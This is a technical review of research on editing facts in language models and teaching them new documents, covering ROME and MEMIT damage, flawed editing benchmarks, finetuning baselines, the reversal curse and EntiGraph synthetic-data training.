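Models often represent related things in an arrangement that mirrors their relations, such as a ring for the months of the year. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied what an edit does to such an arrangement. They trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 artificial entities, arranged in three rings with different random orders. Each fact named the entity one to four places away from another on one of the rings. The model learned at least 93% of the facts for each ring, could infer facts it had never seen, and represented the entities in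 a ring.

They then used ROME to replace the answer to one fact with an entity some distance from the right one. To measure the distortion, they computed the distance between every pair of entities' representations before the edit ($D_\varnothing$) and after it ($D_*$), and took

$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|_F}{\|D_\varnothing\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. On the ring whose facts ROME was supposed to preserve, these were the average effects of a single false edit:

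| Distance from the right answer | Change in recall (points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 places | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 places | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 places | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Even correcting a fact the model had got wrong lowered recall by about 22 points. Distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

A single edit rarely does this much harm to a large model. The two-layer model is tiny, and nearly all the facts it stores depend on the same three rings. But Nishi and colleagues found milder damage in Llama 3 8B after 36 false MEMIT edits about the calendar. For example, the edits changed the month eight months after January from September to August, July or June. The further the edited answers were from the truth, the more the ring of months deformed and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning benchmark.

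These experiments don't prove that the distortion causes the loss, since answers further from the truth may also need larger weight changes that do harm in other ways. The false edits also contradict a tightly ordered set of facts, so an edit that doesn't, such as naming a new chief executive, would probably cause less distortion.

### What the usual tests hide

Most editing tests use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct tokens before it. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and for simplicity that each name is one token. If the model's first token is "Juan", the test marks it wrong, replaces it with "Horacio" and has the model predict the next token. If the model then predicts "Coppola", it gets half marks, even though its own answer would have started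 with "Juan". The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it doesn't check anything the model would have added.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this test with ordinary question answering, in which the prompt contained task instructions, the model continued from its own words until it stopped, and another language model judged the answer. They built a benchmark, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three standard datasets. For each model, they edited in the answers to questions it had got wrong.

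The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. FT-M finetunes only the weights that locate-then-edit methods change. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and store edits in added modules. ROME refers to the corrected version of that method.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, ordinary answers | 1,000 edits, usual test | 1,000 edits, ordinary answers | Unrelated facts after 1,000 edits |
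|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 97.3% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 37.0% | 1.5% | 100.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 80.2% | 19.5% | 18.4% |

For single edits, the average fell from about 96% to 38.5%. Scores on zsRE and CounterFact also fell a lot under the stricter test, so the new questions are not the main reason for the drop. After 1,000 sequential edits, the average over three models was 9.3%. The paper says this average excludes FT-M, but its table shows that it includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average was about 3%.

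MEMIT was at a disadvantage here because it made its edits one at a time. It did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch, but in the batch experiments no method scored above 30% on Llama 3 8B at any batch size. When Yang, Sun and colleagues gave MEMIT 100 edits in five batches of 20, each new batch erased some of the earlier edits, and the later batches were less effective even when first applied.

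They also changed the test one step at a time, using 3,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B:

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

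Cutting off the answer inflates the scores more than teacher forcing does. Some models gave the right name and then repeated it over and over. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". ROME's objective rewards only the tokens of the new object, so it does nothing to make the model stop after them. In some of these cases, then, the model failed to end its answer, which is a real defect but a different one from failing to learn the fact.

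### Was finetuning misjudged?

FT-M did better than the specialised editors in the sequential test, which is surprising because editing papers often treat finetuning as a weak baseline. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) had already questioned that view in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*. They trained GPT-J with LoRA on 10,000 CounterFact edits together and computed the loss only on the new object. For each edit, they also added 15 copies of the prompt with random text in front and 20 unrelated statements from the benchmark's training set.

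The overall score, a harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity, was 86.5, compared with 85.8 for MEMIT and 52.8 for plain finetuning. The unrelated statements made the biggest difference, raising specificity from 38.0 to 72.0. However, the model's text became extremely repetitive. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training data mostly fixed this, but lowered the overall score to 84.8.

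*Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found another problem with the baseline. Editing papers usually train on one fact until the model has memorised it, then move on to the next without returning. Ordinary finetuning goes through the whole dataset several times. With 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, switching to the ordinary order alone raised FT-M's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7%. For an adaptive version of LoRA, the rate rose from 3.8% to 90.5%.

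To see why, the researchers split the 1,000 edits into five groups. When FT-M trained on one fact at a time, the model retained 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. When it cycled through all the facts, every group reached at least 97%. The model's general abilities still suffered until the researchers also averaged each update over a small batch of facts, which made the updates less erratic.

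The final method, LocFT-BF, combines both changes and trains only a small part of the model, such as one MLP matrix in layer 22 of Llama 3. Nearly any layer could learn the edits, and training the later layers harmed general abilities the least. These are the results for 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, with the model writing its own answers. RLEdit is a hypernetwork trained by reinforcement learning.

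| Method | Edited questions | Rewordings | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 57.3% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

LocFT-BF also made 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B. The edited model correctly answered 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of their reworded versions, while its average score on general benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

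This is strong evidence that the old baseline was unfair. The method doesn't solve sequential editing in the strict sense, because it needs to see the earlier edits again. Yang, Tang and colleagues reply that real edits rarely arrive one by one, and that a developer can keep the old edits and retrain on all of them. At their reported 0.27 seconds per edit, retraining on 3,000 edits would take about 14 minutes, so retraining seems reasonable for most uses.

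The lack of a test on neighbouring facts worries me more than the cost.

Gangadhar and Stratos needed to train on 20 unrelated statements per edit to keep other facts intact, while LocFT-BF trains on none. The main comparison uses general benchmarks rather than testing those facts directly, and benchmark scores could stay level even if the model also gave the new answer for similar subjects.

### Stored but unused facts

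An edited model may also store a new fact but fail to use it in a longer answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EtCon* that editing methods train the model to give the new object after a fixed, correct text. In use, the model continues from its own words, which may lead it back to the old fact.

They therefore add a consolidation stage after the edits. The model writes several complete answers to each edited question, and reinforcement learning favours those that score above the group's average. The score rewards a correct final answer, the right format, no extra text, and reasoning that agrees with the answer. On zsRE with Llama 3 8B, this stage raised FT-M's success rate from 16.6% to 62.9% and AlphaEdit's from 18.7% to 50.4%. Without any edits, the stage raised the success rate only from 2.8% to 5.2%.

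That last result shows that the edits help, but it doesn't show that the model had fully stored the facts. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it, so an edit may only need to make that answer likely enough to appear. The consolidation stage also returns to the edited questions and may restore facts that later edits had overwritten, much as LocFT-BF does by cycling through its edits.

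EtCon's own first stage trains selected MLP layers on reasoning written by the model, with the new answer at the end. This stage limits how much each training step can raise a token's probability. With both stages, Llama 3 answered 73.5% of the edited questions correctly after 1,000 sequential edits and 58.2% after 3,000. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for consistency, the model often stated the new fact, then immediately went back to the old one.

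Consolidation can't repair a model that editing has already broken. After AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on QAEdit to zero, consolidation did not raise it. Chaining facts also remained difficult. After EtCon edits, the model answered 24.2% of two-hop questions correctly, whereas the unedited model had answered 69.1% of the original versions.

Scores for the same editor vary a lot between these papers. With the same version of Llama 3, AlphaEdit got 64.5% after 3,000 zsRE edits in Yang, Tang and colleagues' experiments but 18.7% after 1,000 in Li and colleagues'. It is therefore safer to compare scores within a paper than between papers.

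### Half a million real changes

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared editing with retrieval and finetuning on a much larger set of real facts. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 question-answer pairs based on additions and changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They divided these into eight periods and updated five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters one period at a time.

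ROME, its corrected version and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy fell back to roughly its level before editing. LoRA finetuning worked well for about the first 100,000 edits, then its accuracy declined to the original level or below. Thede and colleagues reduced this decline by blending the new LoRA weights into the old ones after each period, with a weight of 0.25. The merged model learned more slowly at first, but overtook ordinary LoRA after about 100,000 edits and forgot very little.

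Retrieval did best overall. It was almost perfect on the original questions, scored 78.6% on rewordings, and at most doubled the time needed to answer. The comparison somewhat overstates retrieval's advantage, because the system stored the edited questions with their answers and only had to find a matching question, which is easier than searching real documents.

Retrieval barely helped with two-hop questions, though. These questions don't name the intermediate subject, and the system found both necessary facts only 10% of the time. Even when it did, the models had trouble combining them.

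### Pretraining in date order

The number of training steps an update takes also depends on how the model first learned the facts. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on yearly records of invented people, whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. Some models saw each person's records in date order, and others saw the same records shuffled. Zhao and Zhu then used LoRA to change a fact or add a new person, and counted the training steps until the new answer became more probable than any competing answer.

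Models trained in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps. In the largest, with 682 million parameters, changing a fact took 49 steps instead of 118 when the records had no dates in the text. Zhao and Zhu explain this with a formula for the number of steps:

$$\hat N = \frac{D_0}{\eta A\,\|g_0\|_1}.$$

Here $D_0$ is the initial gap between the log probabilities of the old and new answers, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_0$ is the initial gradient and $A$ is a constant fitted once for all the models. For the 682-million-parameter model, date order made the gap 1.10 times as large but the gradient 2.40 times as large. The formula therefore predicts 46% as many steps, and it actually took 42%. Date order speeds up learning mainly by making the model respond more strongly to each training step.

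But a model trained entirely in date order forgets earlier years. Zhao and Zhu avoided this by shuffling the older records and keeping only the recent ones in order. With this mixture, each update took 16% to 44% fewer steps and caused 5% to 57% less forgetting of facts about other people than with full shuffling. The mixture also helped ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, reducing MEMIT's computation by up to 46% and AlphaEdit's forgetting by up to 63%.

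A developer can get some of this benefit by continuing to pretrain an existing model. Zhao and Zhu did this briefly with Gemma-2-9B, using the same kind of mixture. Its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%, and later updates took fewer steps than in either the original model or one trained on the same records in shuffled order.

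## Why training directly on a few documents teaches little

The simplest way to teach a model some documents is to continue its pretraining on them as they are. Yang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B and QuALITY, a corpus of 265 articles and short books with 1.3 million tokens. They tested the model on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the texts. The original model got 39.49% right closed-book, and it did worse after training on the corpus.

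The original Llama 3 scored 60.35% when it had retrieved passages in the prompt, so the questions were not too hard for the model. Careless training doesn't seem to explain the result either. Yang and colleagues used a separate set of questions to tune the training, and settled on four passes through the corpus with 10% ordinary text mixed in. They also taught the trained model to follow instructions and asked it to summarise articles from the title and author alone. When they asked for more detail, it made more false claims but added few of the articles' main points.

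They suggest two reasons for the failure. Training heavily on a narrow set of texts may damage the model's general abilities, and a small corpus may express each fact in too few ways for the model to learn it well. They did not test these reasons separately, but other researchers have studied parts of the problem in controlled experiments.

### Facts tied to one wording

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving the person's birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and city of work, always in that order. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on 540 passes through these biographies. They then finetuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it how to answer such questions, and tested it on the other half.

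A model that can recite a text may still be unable to answer questions about it. After pretraining, the model could predict the first token of each detail in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies without changing the facts or the training settings:

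| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them, but only when the model saw several orders for the same person. Replacing "he" or "she" with the person's full name also helped, and adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used similar biographies and also treated varied text as necessary for learning facts rather than memorising sentences.

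These models were trained on nothing else, but pretrained models have had the same problem. Allen-Zhu and Li cite later work by Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues that confirmed their results with a pretrained Llama model, and Llama 3 learned little from the QuALITY documents despite its ordinary pretraining. Pretraining may still help. When Allen-Zhu and Li included varied biographies for only some people, accuracy rose significantly for the others too, so a model trained on many different accounts of famous people may store facts about obscure ones in a more usable form.

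### Facts learned in one direction

Even varied wording may not help if every version presents a fact in the same direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of fictitious celebrities. For 30 celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same direction. The researchers then asked about each fact in both directions, using new wordings. These were the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

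| Order in training | Asked in the same direction | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because an answer had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name. Given a description from the first group, the model assigned the right name about the same probability as a random name, so it had not learned the reverse facts even weakly. The training set also included 30 other celebrities whose facts appeared in both directions, which could have taught the model that such facts are reversible. Neither this nor a dataset more than ten times as large helped.

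The training loss suggests why. If $A$ comes before $B$ in a sentence, next-token training lowers

$$-\log P(B \mid A),$$

and nothing in the loss for that sentence rewards a higher $P(A \mid B)$. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update may add information about $B$ to the model's representation of $A$ without doing the reverse. The company's report might state that the finance director will run the company until March. Training on that sentence helps the model continue from "the finance director", but a reader is more likely to ask who will run the company until March.

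Ordinary pretraining also shows signs of the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. This test is weaker evidence than the finetuning experiment because it only reversed pairs for which GPT-4 had already got the parent right, and because the model's training may have discouraged it from giving personal information. Still, Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity. In a 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples influenced models of up to 52 billion parameters. Examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than those in the reverse order.

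Changing the training method can reduce the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on both the original text and a version with the word order reversed, leaving chosen parts such as names intact. With the same amount of compute, these models did far better on reversal tests than ordinary ones. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on one such test for GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. A new finetuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. The curse therefore seems to come largely from left-to-right training, which is how nearly all current language models learn.

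### Text gives clues that questions leave out

In Allen-Zhu and Li's standard biographies, the employer always comes after four other details. Training on them teaches the model

$$P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birthplace, university, major}),$$

whereas a question about the employer requires $P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name})$. The model can learn the first without the second. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and at least 100 possible birthplaces, so these two details alone are usually enough to identify one of the 100,000 people. The model can then predict the employer perfectly without ever connecting it to the name.

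Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training simple classifiers to predict the details from the model's last hidden layer at different points in a biography. For models trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. For models trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100% as soon as the person's name had appeared.

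This explains why shuffling helped so much. In the texts where the employer comes first, the model has only the name to predict it from. The same explanation fits the original results, where the model answered 33% of questions about birth dates correctly, a much higher share than for other details. The birth date was the only detail that always came directly after the name.

Real documents contain many similar clues. A report has usually described the factory, the board and the dispute between them before it explains why the board delayed the factory. A closed-book question includes only some of this information.

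One remedy is to train on questions and biographies together from the start. With only one biography per person, this raised accuracy to 86.6% on people whose questions the model had not seen. The model first learned facts about people from the questions it was trained on, then gradually learned to connect such facts with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. The method requires many questions, which made up 80% of the entries in this experiment.

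### Repetition and replay

A model needs repeated exposure to learn a fact, so researchers usually train it on a small corpus several times. The model can then keep fitting the exact text more closely without getting better at answering questions about it. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B on descriptions of 24 fictitious companies and measured its loss on separate questions about them. The loss reached its minimum within seven passes and then rose sharply.

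Repetition can also damage abilities unrelated to the documents. Every update makes the model better at predicting these particular texts, and nothing prevents it from getting worse at everything else. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes ordinary pretraining text into the new material. If a share $r$ of the training text is ordinary, the model minimises

$$(1-r)\,L_{\text{documents}} + r\,L_{\text{ordinary}},$$

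where each $L$ is the average next-token loss on that kind of text. A change that helps with the documents but makes ordinary text harder to predict now has a cost. Yang and colleagues set $r$ to 0.1, giving each training batch a 10% chance of coming from RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. In Yang's thesis, replay is the part of the method meant to prevent forgetting, and the synthetic text is meant to make learning efficient.

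If Llama 3 had learned nothing from the raw corpus, its QuALITY score should have stayed near 39.49%. The lower score suggests that training also did some harm, which 10% replay did not fully prevent. More replay might have prevented it, but replay only helps protect what the model already knows. It doesn't add new wordings of the articles or state their facts in the other direction.

### The same text in the prompt

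Models can use facts in the prompt more easily than facts learned in training or added by editing. Berglund and colleagues put one of their celebrity facts in GPT-3's prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked for the reverse. Models of every size, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, got between 96.67% and 100% right. The prompt contains both the name and the description, so the model can match one and copy the other.

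That test is easy because the model doesn't have to find the relevant fact among many others. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison using Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers either finetuned the model on a whole dataset or put the whole dataset in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to several possible answers.

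In a test with 3,600 training examples about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly when the data was in its prompt but scored near zero after finetuning. Each question had four options, so random guessing would have scored 25%. The finetuned model did worse because it preferred names that had appeared after descriptions in training, whatever the question. Its score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to learn the reverse facts.

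The gap was smaller on other tests:

- **Comparisons between nonsense words.** The model learned 100 facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose the correct reversal. The prompt still worked better than finetuning, but by less.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. Finetuning on 69 such examples gave results above chance, and the prompt gave much better ones.
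- **A connected body of facts.** The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and spread facts about them over 2,200 short documents. Finetuning alone now did better than chance on reversals, and the prompt was moderately better overall. When the only fact given about a category was the larger category it belonged to, the prompt helped very little.

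The last dataset most resembles a real collection of documents, and its results suggest that the reversal curse is weaker when other facts support the same answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the second fact may help it work out that an eagle is a bird. The nonsense words may also have made the prompt less effective, because performance on the celebrity test fell when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense. The researchers tested only one model, and with the largest datasets they could put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt because longer prompts caused interference.

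Lampinen and colleagues then used much the same approach as deductive closure training, adding a model's own rewordings, reversals and other inferences to the finetuning data. This greatly improved finetuning, often making it work better than putting the documents in the prompt. The original documents already implied everything in the added text, so finetuning had fallen short mainly because those implications were not stated explicitly.

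Well before these experiments, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared finetuning with RAG as ways to teach a pretrained model the contents of a body of text, in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*. Yang and colleagues report that finetuning Llama 2 models on paraphrased Wikipedia articles in that work brought no consistent improvement.

### Corrupting the text during training

Rewriting documents takes a capable model and a lot of compute, so Pulivarthi and colleagues looked for a way to get more from the original text. Their method, KItCAT, randomly replaces some of the tokens that the model reads but still trains it to predict the correct next token. If $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted text and $x$ the original, the loss is

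$$-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_{t-1}).$$

The replacements change on every pass, so the model almost never sees the same input twice. In "Michael Chen continues to lead product development as the Chief Scientific Officer", one pass might hide "Chen" and "Chief", and another might replace "Chief" with "irrigation". The model can't depend on any one earlier word, which should make it harder for the model to learn the kind of shortcut that Allen-Zhu and Li found. But the words it has to predict stay in their original order, so there is little reason to expect the method to fix the reversal curse.

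The researchers tested it on the company descriptions, two IBM technical manuals and a set of Wikipedia articles on obscure subjects. Another language model judged the closed-book answers. These are averages over the four corpora:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Hidden tokens | Random replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 17.6% | 25.9% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.6% | 17.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% |
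| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 13.9% | 14.8% | 14.4% |

Ordinary training helped a little here, unlike on QuALITY, so it doesn't always make a model worse. The corpora were much smaller, the questions asked for specific facts instead of offering four options, and the researchers used LoRA and stopped training when validation accuracy peaked. Any of these differences could have affected the result.

KItCAT's improvements were less consistent than the paper claims. The gain was about ten points for Mistral with random replacements but at most about two for the other models. With Llama 2 on the Wikipedia articles, both versions in the table scored lower than ordinary training. Versions that chose plausible replacements or hid only important words were usually no better than random corruption. The amount of corruption also mattered. When Mistral was trained on the company descriptions, accuracy was 18.6%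 with 5% of the tokens hidden, 27.1% with 30% hidden, and 19.9% with 50% hidden.

One question was who founded DoodleDreamDelight Publishing and what that person had done before. The correct answer is Emily Chen, a former kindergarten teacher. Mistral answered Emily Carter, a former graphic designer, after ordinary training, but gave the correct name and profession after training with hidden tokens.

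Pulivarthi and colleagues also compared the cost of corruption with that of paraphrasing, again using Mistral and the company descriptions. The compute figures include generating the paraphrases:

| Training text | Compute, relative to ordinary training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 85,000 tokens | 1.0 | 13.6% |
| Original, with hidden tokens | 1.5 | 27.6% |
| Paraphrased, 397,000 tokens | 9.9 | 27.4% |
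| Paraphrased, with corruption | 14.8 | 43.4% |

On this corpus, corruption matched paraphrasing with less than a sixth of the compute. Combining the two worked much better than either alone, and applying corruption to EntiGraph's text worked better still, reaching 53.1%.

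## Expanding a small corpus into synthetic text

Linear algebra is easy for a language model to learn because the training data covers it in textbooks, lecture notes, forum discussions and code. Yang and colleagues contrast this with a new area of mathematics that only a few textbooks describe. Paraphrasing those textbooks produces more text, but it doesn't add the analysis and applications that the other kinds of writing contain. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model write about how the people, places and ideas in a document relate to each other. They then train the model they want to teach on this text.

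### How EntiGraph works

EntiGraph takes one document at a time and works in two steps:

1. The generator, which is the model that writes the synthetic text, reads the document and returns a short summary and a list of entities. The prompt asks for as many people, places, objects and concepts as it can find.
2. The generator reads the document again, this time with two of the entities. It retells the document twice, emphasising a different entity each time, and then discusses how the two interact. It does this for every pair of entities and, in the same way, for some sets of three.

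For the company's report, the list might include the board, the failed acquisition, the finance director, the successor and the factory. Given the report and the pair "finance director" and "factory", the generator might write this as its discussion:

> In the report on the company's change of chief executive, the finance director runs the company until March, and the decision on the factory is on hold until the successor's review. The successor will therefore probably make that decision.

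The report contains both facts but never connects them. The two retellings also help, because one can begin with the factory and the other with the finance director, so the same fact appears in different orders and after different context. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed this kind of variety before they could answer questions about the biographies.

A document with $n$ entities has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ sets of three, so thirty entities give 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. Each pair or set gives a different request to the generator. If the request is always "paraphrase this article", the outputs vary only through the generator's randomness.

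### Results on articles and lectures

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the QuALITY corpus from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. They trained Llama 3 8B on the synthetic text for two passes, with the same share of replay as before, and tested it on the same multiple-choice questions. The table also shows how models did with the source text in the prompt, either as retrieved passages (Llama) or as the whole article (the GPT models).

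| Model | Closed-book | With source text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.49% | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.22% | 62.60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.81% | 72.60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51.30% | 86.09% |

Training raised the closed-book score by 16.7 points, about 80% of the gain from retrieval. That is a good result, because the test made retrieval easy. Every question named the article and its author, every stored passage began with the same details, and the system found the right article for 99.63% of the questions. Combining both methods scored only 2.25 points higher than retrieval alone, presumably because the passages already contained much of what the model had learned.

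The trained models often failed to answer in the required format. Yang and colleagues therefore sampled 64 answers to each question, discarded any that didn't end in a valid choice, and picked one of the rest at random. The scores are a fair measure of what the models had learned, but they don't show how often the models failed to give a usable answer.

The researchers also trained models on random subsets of the synthetic corpus to see how the amount of text affected accuracy. Accuracy rose log-linearly, so each doubling of the text added about the same number of points. Training on paraphrases worked much worse. To produce them, the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4 Turbo to rewrite each article for a toddler, in the style of Wikipedia, or in language that only a scholar would understand. They stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was already well below EntiGraph's and rising more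 slowly, so they did not compare the two methods at 455 million tokens.

Differences in wording probably don't explain this gap. In his thesis, Yang measured what share of the short token sequences in each kind of synthetic text also appeared in the source article. For sequences of eight tokens, the overlap was 0.24% for EntiGraph and 0.51% for paraphrases. For sequences of four, EntiGraph had slightly more overlap, at 3.66% against 3.04%. Both methods mostly used new wording, so EntiGraph's advantage seems to come from which facts it combines.

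The thesis also reports the same experiment on 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, which total only 124,000 tokens. Training on 32 million tokens of EntiGraph text raised accuracy on exam questions from 48.26% to 53.87%. The gain was smaller than on QuALITY, but the questions were harder and some had several correct answers.

### Summaries from memory

Multiple-choice questions include the right answer, so Yang and colleagues also had both this model and the one trained on the raw articles summarise articles from memory. GPT-4 split each summary into claims, checked them against the article, and judged which of the true ones mattered to the article's main message. The researchers then divided the number of false claims and the number of true claims that mattered by the corresponding numbers for a human-written summary.

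Unlike the model trained on the raw articles, the EntiGraph model added more of the important claims and only a few more false ones when prompted for longer summaries. Its rate of false claims was similar to that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

One of the stories, "Cosmic Yo-Yo", is about two men who haul asteroids to Earth and compete with the Saylor brothers to deliver one for a wedding. The EntiGraph model described this plot correctly, including the yo-yo trick the men use to win. The model trained on the raw articles instead described a young woman named Susan who finds a device for travelling through time and space.

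The EntiGraph model was less accurate about "Beach Scene", in which an animal called Purnie can stop time. Purnie uses the last of his strength to rescue a group of explorers, and then dies. The model's summary correctly included his name, the birthday trip to the beach, the power to stop time and the explorers who try to capture him. But it described Purnie as a young boy who uses his powers to save himself and other animals. The other model described "Beach Scene" as a painting.

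### A toy model of synthesis

A language model can learn more from text that contains no new facts. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model that represents knowledge as a graph. Each entity is a point, and an arrow from $x$ to $y$ means that the corpus directly states how $x$ relates to $y$. They assume that training is pure memorisation, so a language model trained on the corpus learns exactly these arrows and infers nothing from them.

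Synthesis then adds arrows by repeating three steps:

1. Draw an ordered pair of different entities $(x, y)$ at random, with every pair equally likely.
2. Look for the shortest path of arrows from $x$ to $y$ in the original graph. If there is no path, do nothing.
3. If there is one, write text about it. A model trained on that text learns an arrow from $x$ to every entity along the path, including $y$.

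If a corpus states only the chain A→B→C→D, it covers three of the 12 ordered pairs of its four entities. Three more pairs (A→C, B→D and A→D) can be reached by following the arrows. The other six run backwards along the chain, so no amount of sampling can add them.

Drawing (A, C) adds A→C, and drawing (A, D) adds both A→C and A→D. The arrow A→C therefore has two chances in 12 of appearing on each draw, while B→D and A→D have one each. After $t$ draws, A→C is still missing with probability $(10/12)^t$, and each of the other two with probability $(11/12)^t$. The expected number of known pairs is

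$$3 + \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{10}{12}\right)^t\right) + 2\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^t\right).$$

| Draws | Expected pairs known |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 5.7 |
| 48 | 6.0 |

Between 3 and 24 draws, each doubling of the number of draws adds about 0.6 or 0.7 pairs. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, this would look much like the straight line in the QuALITY results. Beyond 24 draws the gains shrink, and the total approaches six pairs.

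A larger graph has many different chances in place of these two, which gives a sum of many exponentials:

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1 - a_k)^t\right).$$

Here $p$ is the share of pairs that the corpus states and $C$ is the share that synthesis can add. A fraction $\mu(k)$ of the pairs synthesis can add have probability $a_k$ of appearing on each draw. In the chain, $p$ and $C$ are both 3/12. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then more and more slowly until it levels off.

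The gain can be much larger than in the chain. Suppose there are 100 entities, and each possible pair has a 3% chance of being stated in the corpus. By the formula for large random graphs, the reachable share of pairs is about $(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho \approx 0.06$ is the smaller solution of $\rho = e^{3(\rho - 1)}$. Direct training would teach the model 3% of the pairs, and enough synthesis would teach it about 88%.

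Yang and colleagues fitted a sum of three exponentials to the QuALITY results. With $x$ as the number of synthetic tokens in millions, the predicted accuracy in per cent is

$$64.5 - 13.8\,(0.9989)^x - 8.5\,(0.8961)^x - 3.9\,(0.0546)^x.$$

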